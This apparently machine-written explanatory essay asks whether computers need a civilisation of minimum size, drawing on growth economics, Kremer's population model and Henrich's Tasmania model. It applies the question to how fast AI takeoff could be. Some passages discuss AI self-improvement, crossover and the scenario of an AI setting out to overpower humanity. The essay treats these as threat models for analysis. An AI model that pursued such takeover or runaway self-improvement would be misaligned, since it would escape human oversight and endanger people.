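# Does building advanced computers require a civilisation of a minimum size and organisation, and would that limit the speed of AI takeoff?

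## The claim about computers and the question about AI

People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they built the first programmable computers in the early 1940s. Within a few decades, computers went from a handful of room-sized machines to ordinary office equipment. At the start of that period, the world had more than two billion people and already had universities, telephone networks, electrical industries and governments able to pay for research. The number of people and the ways they worked together had changed over those tens of thousands of years, but their brains hardly had.

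Some writers conclude that a civilisation needs a minimum size and level of organisation before it can build computers. They often infer that if no single human or tribe could build a computer, then a single artificial intelligence (AI) system about as able as a human could not do very much either, and powerful AI would have to wait for something on the scale of a civilisation. This matters for the speed of *AI takeoff*, the passage from AI roughly as capable as a human to AI far more capable than humanity. A takeoff of a few days would leave people almost no time to respond if something went wrong, while one of several decades would leave time for laws, tests and second attempts.

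### The argument in steps

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making a computer takes many specialists, because no one person can master all the knowledge and skill that go into it.
2. Only a large and well-organised population can support so many specialists.
3. Progress in AI needs work on a comparable scale.
4. So AI cannot rise quickly from a small base, such as one system or one laboratory.

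*Division of labour* is the economists' term for splitting work among specialists who each know only a part of the whole. "Well-organised" refers here to *organisational capacity*, a society's ability to coordinate its specialists through records, money, firms, states, schools and transport. A small country that trades with the whole world can use the whole world's knowledge, so "large" refers to the size of the *connected population*, the people who can learn from and trade with one another, regardless of borders.

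Several writers have made parts of this argument. The philosopher Magnus Vinding comes close to making all of it in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, which Sotala (2017) quotes and answers in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. Vinding defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and argues that this ability lies mostly in tools, among which he counts language, inherited ideas and the economy. Nobody could build a laptop, or even a pencil, alone. A tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees, he writes, "rule the Earth about equally little", but humans pull ahead because they accumulate information through language and because millions of them cooperate. He concludes that the arrival of human-level AI is the wrong moment to watch for. In his view, an AI that meant to overpower humanity would first have to match what human society can do, and the easiest way to get there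 would be to work with that society. Sotala adds that J. Storrs Hall and the economist Robin Hanson had made similar arguments earlier.

*When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding 2020), an excerpt published online, discusses the common picture of an AI that rewrites its own software and so outpaces everyone else. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress, and the task would again be to advance the entire economy. Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its next chips on computers that use its own faster chips, which is self-improvement by any ordinary standard, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

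Other writers each contribute one step of the argument. In a summary of his own essay, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the AI researcher François Chollet says that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation and only partly in the brain. The novelist Charlie Stross asked how many people an advanced industrial civilisation needs to keep going. In *The Tasmania Effect*, Farrell (2010) connected that question with anthropologists' work on small populations that lose their technology.

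The conclusion does not follow from the third premise alone. Even if AI needs the equivalent of a civilisation, its rise will be slow only if a civilisation's worth of workers and equipment takes long to assemble. This is true for humans, since a new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but much less clear for software. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be lethal, address the objection in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. They reply that a company can copy a trained system onto as many computers as it has. Vinding doubts, based on recent trends in growth and in hardware, that the growth rate of the world economy will rise sharply again, but he grants that it has done so in the past. So even if AI can grow only along with the whole economy, it does not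 follow that it can grow only slowly.

### Inventing, producing and maintaining

"Building a computer" can mean inventing, producing or maintaining one, and each makes different demands on a society. The *threshold to invent* is the minimum size and organisation a society needs to devise a technology that nobody has yet made. Such a society has to support research that leads nowhere and sciences whose use nobody can foresee. The *threshold to produce* is the minimum for making the technology once people know how. It may be much lower than the threshold to invent, because the method is already known, or higher, if a laboratory can make a single specimen but only an industry can make millions. The *threshold to maintain* is the minimum for continuing production, which includes replacing worn machines, finding new ore and training successors for those who retire.

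Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, offers a thought experiment that separates these. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks stay (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. Chip production would stop even though billions of people remained and the inventions had already been made. If Lee is right, a society needs enough people with particular skills, passed on without a break, and the size of its population alone is a poor measure of whether it has them.

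The thresholds are even further apart for AI. An AI system that starts work today does not need to invent the computer, and the factories already exist, with people to run them. A need for a large supporting population would matter for the further inventions and additional chips that AI progress requires, and for maintaining the computers and factories if humans stopped doing so. Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI joined to mines, factories, power plants and robots so that it can keep growing its own population with no human labour. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. They also disagree about how many human workers an AI-run economy would need shortly before that point. Cotra finds thousands plausible, while Lee thinks tens of millions is closer. But Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone, and takeoff could happen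 before it, since AI could become far more capable than humanity while people still ran the chip factories.

### Thresholds and gradual effects

A *threshold* is a level below which something cannot be done at all. Much of what people say about population and technology is equally consistent with the weaker claim that smaller societies do the same things later or with more effort. Suppose that a computer requires K earlier discoveries, and that N people make discoveries at a rate of aN a year, where a is the yearly output of one person. Starting from nothing, they need K/(aN) years to make those discoveries. Half the population would take twice as long and a tribe would take far longer, but this model has no minimum population.

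If people also forget, so that a fraction d of what they know drops out of use every year, knowledge stops growing at aN/d discoveries, where losses equal gains. If a computer requires more discoveries than that, the population will never build one. Only a population larger than dK/a can reach the K discoveries required. Forgetting therefore creates a minimum population, whereas without it a smaller population would only take longer. The fact that computers appeared late, and in a world with a large population, doesn't show which account is right, because both predict it.

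The distinction matters just as much for AI, where both sides of the dispute appeal to thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, suggests that AI systems might lack an ability, such as long-term memory, and that once somebody supplies it they would pull away as humans once pulled away from other animals. It also names feedback loops, in which AIs build smarter AIs, as a common cause of such jumps. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, agrees that humans crossed a line that chimpanzees did not, but draws the opposite lesson, because he regards the gap in technological competence as a step from zero to one, which can happen only once.

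### What counts as a computer

The answer also depends on the machine. A mechanical calculator adds and carries with gear wheels, which a seventeenth-century craftsman could cut in a workshop. The machines of the 1940s used relays (electrically operated switches) or vacuum tubes, both of which the telephone and radio industries already made in quantity. A modern microchip has billions of transistors on a piece of silicon, and only a few very expensive factories can make the most advanced ones. An *AI accelerator* is a microchip designed for the arithmetic that AI models require, and AI companies install tens of thousands of them in data centres.

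The philosopher Nick Bostrom traced part of this line, from relays through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). In a note, he estimated that continuing it required about 400 engineers for each new chip, over $2 billion for a modern factory and $20 to $30 billion a year for research across the industry. He added that these figures had been growing. A village could house 400 engineers but could not supply them with silicon wafers, lenses, pure gases or electricity, and the full requirement depends on how far back along those supply chains one counts.

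So the claim that computers need a civilisation could be false for the calculator, doubtful for the relay machine and true for the accelerator. The AI that companies now build runs on accelerators, so they are the relevant case for takeoff. Even for accelerators, chipmakers now use more people and organisation than the bare minimum, because they compete on speed and price. A society that accepted slow, clumsy chips might need far fewer people.

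### How fast a takeoff could be

Much of the vocabulary for takeoff comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace (2014) summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, her reading group guide to the book. Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff, which takes decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one.

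Superintelligence is at the far end, and Bostrom had defined it in his earlier paper as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Naam calls Intel a superintelligence, but it isn't one by this definition. The two camps disagree partly about what the word should cover.

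Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a quotient:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether it comes from researchers, the firms that pay them, or the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if recalcitrance doubles too. Bostrom thinks the recalcitrance of human organisations is high, because a vast amount of effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He thinks it might be low for AI, because a project can buy more hardware, a capable system can read what humanity has already written, and one last insight might complete a design that is otherwise ready.

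The supposed need for a civilisation could affect either term. Perhaps only the combined effort of millions of people supplies enough optimisation power. Or perhaps recalcitrance rises once the easy gains in software run out and each further step requires new chip factories and power stations. Such a factor is a *bottleneck*, an input that limits output however much the other inputs grow.

Bostrom uses *crossover* to mean the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Before the crossover, outsiders supply most of the effort, and intelligence grows linearly if both their effort and recalcitrance are constant. After the crossover, effort grows with the system's intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and linearly if recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence.

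Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak feedback loop. To reach crossover, a project has to produce most of what it needs for its own progress, and Grace doubts that Bostrom has shown why an AI project would. Projects often attract more money and talent without coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. Her doubt is close to Vinding's argument. If an AI project depends on the whole economy for chips, energy and ideas, crossover lies near the level of a civilisation, but if it needs little besides better software, crossover may lie not far above the level of a good research laboratory.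 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length over a related question, whether one project could outgrow everyone else.

Tom Davidson defines takeoff differently in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period starts well before human-level AI and ends before Bostrom's does, so lengths of takeoff under the two definitions can't be compared directly.

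A fast takeoff in capability also doesn't guarantee that the physical world will change equally fast. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, finds it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. How soon they could then build molecular machines or starships depends on how hard those things are to build, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. AI research might therefore not need a civilisation, while heavy engineering still would.

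### What the evidence could show

Nobody can rerun history with fewer people, so the available evidence is indirect. Economic models can show how a larger population would come to have better technology, and whether that mechanism implies a true minimum population or only gradual improvement as population grows. Isolated peoples and laboratory groups come closer to a test because group size varies while brains stay the same, but the tools studied are much simpler than a chip. Statistics on past states can show whether size and record-keeping grew together, and which grew first. None of those states built a computer, so the statistics cannot show how many people are needed to build one.

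The history of the first computers gives numbers for invention, but they come from one connected world in which everyone drew on the same science. Counting the people behind today's chips gives a number that is sufficient but not necessarily the minimum, since no firm or state has tried to find out how few people would be enough.

All of this concerns humans. Whether AI has a similar need depends on whether copies of a trained system can replace a population of specialists, and on how much of existing human industry they can use. Growth models can calculate the speed of takeoff from assumptions about bottlenecks and how hard AI is to improve, but those assumptions need separate evidence. The best source is the record of AI systems at work, especially how output changes when one copy becomes a thousand.

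## What economic theory says about population and technology

Economists have a standard reason to expect larger populations to produce better technology. Ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Any number of families can use the same recipe, for example. Working out a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it afterwards or a million do, and a million farmers are far more likely than a thousand to include someone who works it out.

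In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) turned this reasoning into a model of the last million years and compared the model with estimates of world population.

### Kremer's model

People in the model produce output from labour and land:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. The amount of land doesn't change, so Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing output by p then gives income per person, A p^(α−1). Since α is less than 1, income per person falls as more people share the same land.

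Kremer then adds Thomas Malthus's principle that the food supply limits population. Population rises when income is above a subsistence level, ȳ, and falls when income is below it. If it adjusts quickly, income stays at ȳ, which means that

A = ȳ p^(1−α)

Technology therefore grows (1−α) times as fast as population. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

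The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same small chance of finding an idea, however many other people there are, and everyone shares whatever anyone finds. If each idea improves technology by a given percentage, then

growth rate of A = g p

where g is research productivity per person. Replacing the left-hand side with (1−α) times the growth rate of population gives Kremer's main result:

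growth rate of p = g p / (1−α)

In Kremer's simple model, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so the model reaches an infinite population at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and put the date at Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to grow and can't keep up once technology improves fast enough, so income rises above subsistence. At high incomes people have fewer children, which stops the population from becoming infinite.

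### The record of world population

Some of Kremer's figures are below. Each growth rate is the yearly average from that date to the next one in his series.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
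| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

Kremer found that, across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. A straight line fitted to the data passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When he gave longer periods more weight, that share fell to 62 per cent. Leaving out everything before 200 BC hardly changed the slope.

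The 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because growth rates before 1700 are all tiny beside those of the twentieth century, and a line can pass close to them without predicting them well. At the rate Kremer's slope implies, a population of 4 million would take about 24,000 years to double, but in his own table it doubles in little more than 6,000. He replies that growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600.

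That reply depends on the early figures, which are poor. For the period from 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer relies mainly on an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls many of its estimates little more than guesses. Kremer had argued that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. But Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones rounded their figures and often inferred a population from their view of the economy, so the errors aren't random. Other long-run series offer little independent check. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*,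 Angus Maddison's figures before 1500 draw heavily on the same atlas, and Bradford De Long's use Kremer's population estimates.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation in earlier growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that, even without the unreliable data for AD 1 to 1500, growth accelerates over longer spans and clearly accelerates after 1500.

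David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of long-run growth, added that growth can accelerate without the growth rate being proportional to size. He estimates that since 10,000 BC the growth rate of world output has risen with output to the power of about 0.55. Doubling output would then raise the growth rate by about 46 per cent, whereas Kremer's rule would double it. Roodman is also open to jumps, because his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output in 1820 being as high as it was.

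Whether growth jumped or accelerated gradually matters for the idea of a minimum population. In some economic models, an economy either stagnates or grows steadily, with a tipping point in between. Kremer objects that these models class most of history as stagnation, including the periods that produced the wheel, Euclidean geometry, the plough and the compass. The population figures are too poor to show whether growth jumped, but they show that it was much faster when there were billions of people than when there were millions. Writing, cities and trade grew over the same period, and their effects can't be separated from that of population using a single series for the whole world. Kremer therefore also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another.

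### A more general equation

Kremer's simple model implies that the growth rate of technology should keep rising with population. After the Second World War population grew quickly, but productivity growth stayed level or fell. The economist Charles Jones had proposed a more flexible equation, which Kremer adopts in a general form:

dA/dt = g R^ψ A^φ

- dA/dt is the improvement in technology per year.
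- R is research effort, such as the number of people looking for new ideas. Kremer uses the whole population p, which amounts to assuming that a constant share of people do research.
- g is the productivity of that effort.
- ψ (psi) measures how research effort adds up. If ψ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they help one another, as people may do in cities.
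- φ (phi) measures the effect of existing technology on further research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if people have already made the easy ones.

In the simple model, ψ and φ both equal 1. If φ is less than 1, a constant research effort still improves technology every year, but by a shrinking percentage. Steady percentage growth then requires growing effort. If effort grows at rate n, technology eventually grows at rate ψn/(1−φ).

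The ratio ψ/(1−φ) measures the *returns to research effort*, or how much technology improves when research effort rises by a given proportion. Kremer combined his historical result with modern growth of 2 per cent a year in technology and 1 per cent in population to get 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ. The ratio is therefore 2, which means that doubling research effort eventually quadruples the level of technology. Weaknesses in the population data also affect these estimates. Researchers also use this equation to model AI takeoff by counting the work of AI systems as part of R.

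Neither equation contains a threshold. With constant effort, and φ below 1, the time it takes to get from technology level A₀ to level A₁ is

t = (A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)) / ((1−φ) g R^ψ)

which is finite for any R above zero. If ψ is 1, a population one-thousandth the size takes a thousand times as long. With Kremer's 6/5 it takes about 4,000 times as long, so a century's progress would take some 400,000 years. A tribe would never build a computer in practice, but only because progress is so slow.

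### How a minimum population can arise

Forgetting creates a minimum population in Kremer's model too, as he notes in a footnote. If people lose a fraction δ of their technology every year, the simple model becomes

growth rate of A = g p − δ

which is zero when p equals δ/g. A larger population improves its technology, which feeds more people, who improve it further. A smaller one loses technology, can then feed fewer people, and loses still more. Kremer accepts that this may have happened on some small islands but thinks it matters little for the world as a whole.

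In the general equation with φ below 1, forgetting puts a ceiling on technology for any given research effort:

highest A = (g R^ψ / δ)^(1/(1−φ))

With Kremer's values, the highest level of technology a society can sustain rises with the square of research effort, so halving the population would cut that level to a quarter. Writing, schools and printing help preserve knowledge. They reduce δ, so a society needs fewer people to sustain a given level of technology.

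Fixed costs can also create a minimum population if they recur. A *fixed cost* stays the same however many units people make or use. Suppose a chip factory costs $2 billion, roughly Bostrom's figure from 1998, and each person can spare $100 a year for it. Then 20 million people can pay for it in one year and 2 million can pay for it in ten, so the cost delays the smaller population but doesn't stop it. But if the factory wears out after five years, replacing it costs $400 million a year, and fewer than 4 million people can't keep one running continuously. This minimum for keeping a factory running falls if people become richer or build cheaper factories.

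### Specialists and the cost of coordinating them

All these equations assume that any one person might find an idea, and they leave out the division of labour. Adam Smith thought the division of labour was the main source of productivity and that the size of the market limits it. Someone who only straightens wire for pins needs enough buyers of pins to fill the working day, and a village has too few. On this view, a computer industry with thousands of narrow specialties requires a huge market.

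Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, disagree that market size is usually what holds specialisation back. In their model, a product requires a long list of tasks, all of them essential. A team of n people divides the list equally, so each person has fewer tasks to learn and gets better at them. If that were the whole story, the best team would include everyone in the market, just as Smith's view suggests. But larger teams are also harder to coordinate. Members have more reason to shirk, one specialist can hold up all the others, and misunderstandings multiply. A simplified version of their equation for net output per person is

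y = b n^θ − c n^β

where b rises with general knowledge, c is the level of coordination costs, θ measures the gain from specialising, and β, which is larger than θ, measures how fast coordination costs grow. Adding people pays until the extra benefit equals the extra cost, which happens at

n = (θb / βc)^(1/(β−θ))

If θ is ½ and β is 1, halving coordination costs makes the best team four times as large. The size of the market matters only if it is smaller than the best team size.

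Becker and Murphy ask why the several pin factories in England, Smith's own example, didn't merge and specialise further. If merging would have cost more than it gained, coordination rather than market size limited specialisation. They also note that a big city has many paediatricians with much the same skills, which shouldn't happen if market size were the only limit. They attribute most of the long-run growth in specialisation to greater knowledge and cheaper coordination. European cities in the sixteenth century had perhaps a few hundred occupations, while the telephone directory of even a small American city listed thousands of specialised services.

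This evidence consists of examples, and Becker and Murphy concede that a defender of Smith could reinterpret many of them. A city's specialists might have narrow trades because the city has many customers or because specialists can meet easily there. Still, the model gives a reason to take organisational capacity as seriously as population. Trust, enforceable contracts, stable laws and working markets all reduce c, so a small, well-organised society could support more specialists than a large, badly organised one. But the model has no threshold below which production stops. A smaller team produces less per person, but even someone who works alone and does every task badly produces something.

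### The burden of knowledge

A lone worker can make a product, however slowly, unless it requires more knowledge than one person can learn. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that inventors increasingly face this problem. As knowledge accumulates, each new inventor has to study for longer or master a smaller part of it. Those who specialise need colleagues who know the other parts.

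Jones tested this on US patents. Across some 2.1 million patents from 1975 to 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade, although he could find ages for only a minority of them, and those weren't a random sample. Inventors who worked alone became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Teams were larger in fields where patents drew on more earlier work. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

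Jones also gives the example of the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip design. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin, who joined them, was probably the only person in the world who did.

The patent data support the claim that invention requires more people as knowledge grows. They are little help in estimating how many people a civilisation needs, because a patent doesn't list the inventors' teachers or the people who made their instruments. In Jones's model, a person can always learn more with greater effort, so the model doesn't imply a minimum number of people either. A minimum appears only if there is a firm limit to what one person can learn, which human lifespans make plausible. If a technology needs D units of knowledge and nobody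 can hold more than m, then at least D/m people have to work together.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how such limits might add up to a population. Suppose that making computers requires 10,000 specialties, each with at least 500 people, and that 5 per cent of the population can work in them while everyone else grows food, raises children and does all the other work. Then the population must be at least

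10,000 × 500 / 0.05 = 100 million

These numbers are invented for illustration, and the answer is sensitive to them. If 20 per cent of people could work in these specialties, a population of 25 million would be enough. It also matters why each specialty needs 500 people. It might need that many to preserve its knowledge. If only five people understood a process, a few deaths could erase that knowledge, while a group of 500 could lose members and still train successors. Or the specialty might have enough work to occupy 500 people full-time.

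Suppose each person could master ten specialties. If the 500 people in each specialty are there to preserve knowledge, one person can count towards ten specialties, so the country needs 500,000 specialists instead of 5 million, and a population of 10 million instead of 100 million. But each specialist can spend only a tenth of their working life on each specialty, so 500 of them do the work of 50 full-time people. The lower population figure holds only if 50 full-time workers are enough for each specialty. If each needs 500, the country still needs 100 million people, unless it makes fewer computers or uses labour-saving machines.

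### Who shares the ideas

The 100 million people in this calculation must be connected, but they need not live in one country. Kremer's model similarly assumes that everyone uses the same stock of ideas. He argues that using world population is reasonable because inventions such as fire and iron tools had thousands of years to spread. He points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was rich because it could use technology invented elsewhere.

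The assumption fails where people have no contact. If 100 million people lived in ten equal groups that never met, then in Kremer's simple model technology in each group would grow at a tenth of the rate it would if they were all connected. The groups would also waste effort repeating each other's discoveries, and none would have enough people for the 10,000 specialties. Groups with slow contact would fall somewhere in between, and Kremer notes that his model leaves out the slow spread of technology.

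People need time and education, as well as contact with others, to add to what they learn. Kremer allows for this in a version of his model where each person's chance of inventing something rises with income. When more people share the same land, each is poorer and so invents less. But on his estimate of land's share of output, a larger population would produce fewer inventions in total only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. He still thinks political and economic institutions can matter more than population when comparing countries or decades.

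## Evidence from isolated peoples and laboratory groups

When the last Ice Age ended, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges. For thousands of years afterwards, five regions had almost no contact with each other: the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. Some had far larger populations than others, so their separation is the closest thing in history to an experiment on population size.

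### Five separate regions

Kremer used this separation to test his growth model. If larger populations invent more, the region with the most land, which could feed the most people at the start, should have had the best technology when Columbus's voyage ended the separation. Comparing regions by land area is safer than comparing them by their population in 1500, because good technology could have increased a region's population but not its land area.

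| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Way of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced technology of the five |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.03 | Hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 | Hunting and gathering with fewer tools |
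| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | The last inhabitants had died out |

The order by land area matches the order by technology. If size made no difference and every order were equally likely, the chance of a match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

Those odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. They count against chance, but a larger region also has more kinds of climate and more wild species to domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of population. Kremer also knew the ranking before he tested it. Flinders Island adds little, since a very small population can die out through disease or bad luck without losing any technology first.

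Kremer's model predicts the ranking of the regions better than their actual population densities. Kremer started every region at the same density and set the productivity of research so that the model matched the Old World. The model then predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas in 1500, less than a sixth of the figure in Kremer's source. Many scholars think the Americas had more people than that source says, which would widen the gap. The model correctly implies hardly any growth for Australia and Tasmania. Kremer calls his assumptions heroic and finds it surprising that such a crude model fits as well as it does.

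### How Tasmania lost tools

Tasmania is more informative than the ranking, because archaeologists can follow what happened there after it was cut off from Australia. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. The sea later separated the two with a strait about 200 kilometres wide. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes the 10,000 years of isolation that followed as the longest on record. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets, sewn bark canoes and axes with ground edges.

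In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that isolation caused much of this difference, and describes a slow loss of skills. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones vanish from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago, though one archaeologist has suggested that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer, so an explanation has to cover the improvement of some skills as well as the loss of others.

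In Henrich's model, N learners in each generation all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them do worse than their teacher, and the typical shortfall is α. But learners make different mistakes, and the spread of their results is β. A few turn out better than the teacher by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. More learners means a better chance of an outstanding one. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, and finds that each generation

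change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant of about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is what a typical learner loses by copying imperfectly. The second is what the group gains by having many people to choose from.

Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel out, so that α = β(ε + ln N). Dividing by β and rearranging gives the critical population:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

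The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. It is high when learners usually fall far short of their teacher and all fall short in much the same way. The number of learners required rises steeply with it:

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners required (N*) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 12 | 91,000 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the minimum population by about 2.7. Below this threshold, average skill falls in every generation, even if gifted individuals keep appearing, because too few students come close to matching them. Henrich uses this to explain why useful tools didn't return to Tasmania over thousands of years. People may have reinvented them many times without the skill spreading and lasting.

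N is the number of people learning a skill, which is much smaller than the population. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and excludes children and older people, which leaves about 800 learners. That many people could maintain a skill of difficulty 7 but not one of difficulty 8, though a larger network that included the mainland could have maintained the harder skill. This would explain why stone-working improved while harder crafts declined.

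Colonists' estimates of Tasmania's population before colonisation ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000. If the same share were learners, N would be 400 to 4,000. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of N, this tenfold range changes the difficulty of the hardest skill that Tasmanians could have sustained only from 6.6 to 8.9.

The logarithm also means that the model has a minimum group size for each skill, but no single minimum for technology as a whole. A group of N learners can maintain skills up to a difficulty of ln N + 0.577. As the group shrinks, it loses skills one at a time, starting with the hardest. A tenfold increase in learners raises the difficulty limit by 2.3, whether the group grows from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to ten million.

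### The dispute over Tasmania

The anthropologist Dwight Read rejects both the model and Henrich's account of Tasmania. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they did. Difficult skills take time to learn, he argues, and people don't spend that time if a simpler tool will do. He attributes the loss of skills to changes in how people get food, which leave some skills unused, rather than to a shortage of experts.

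Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replies that learners could hardly have known what they were giving up. If nobody on the island made boomerangs, a young hunter couldn't compare the effort of learning to make and throw one with the meat it would bring in. People could find out only by trying, and the later archaeological record doesn't contain the many half-finished bone tools that such trials would leave. Henrich adds that learners usually judge such trade-offs by copying successful people, so the mechanism in his model would still apply.

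Read also objects that nobody can find and copy the best practitioner on a whole island. Henrich agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but says it works against his conclusion. If learners can reach only the best person nearby, the effective population N is smaller and skills disappear more easily. He also considers a version in which a fraction p of learning comes from the best practitioner and the rest from parents. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of his equation by p, so skills change more slowly, but the critical population stays the same.

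A further objection is that the model needs implausibly large values of α/β. Henrich answers with the example of a grandmaster archer who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. The typical shortfall (α) is 120 and the spread (β) is 20, so α/β is 6. Under his equation, the best of the 1,000 students would score about 180, beating the grandmaster. With only ten students, the best would score about 88. The example makes a value of 6 believable for archery, but nobody has measured α and β for any of the skills that Tasmanians lost. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would do so by experiment.

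The two also disagree about whether Tasmania's environment explains its tools. Henrich compares the island with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which has a similar climate and lies further from the equator. People there hunted seals and birds, as Tasmanians did, but they also had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn skin clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence that complex tools can be useful on a cold coast.

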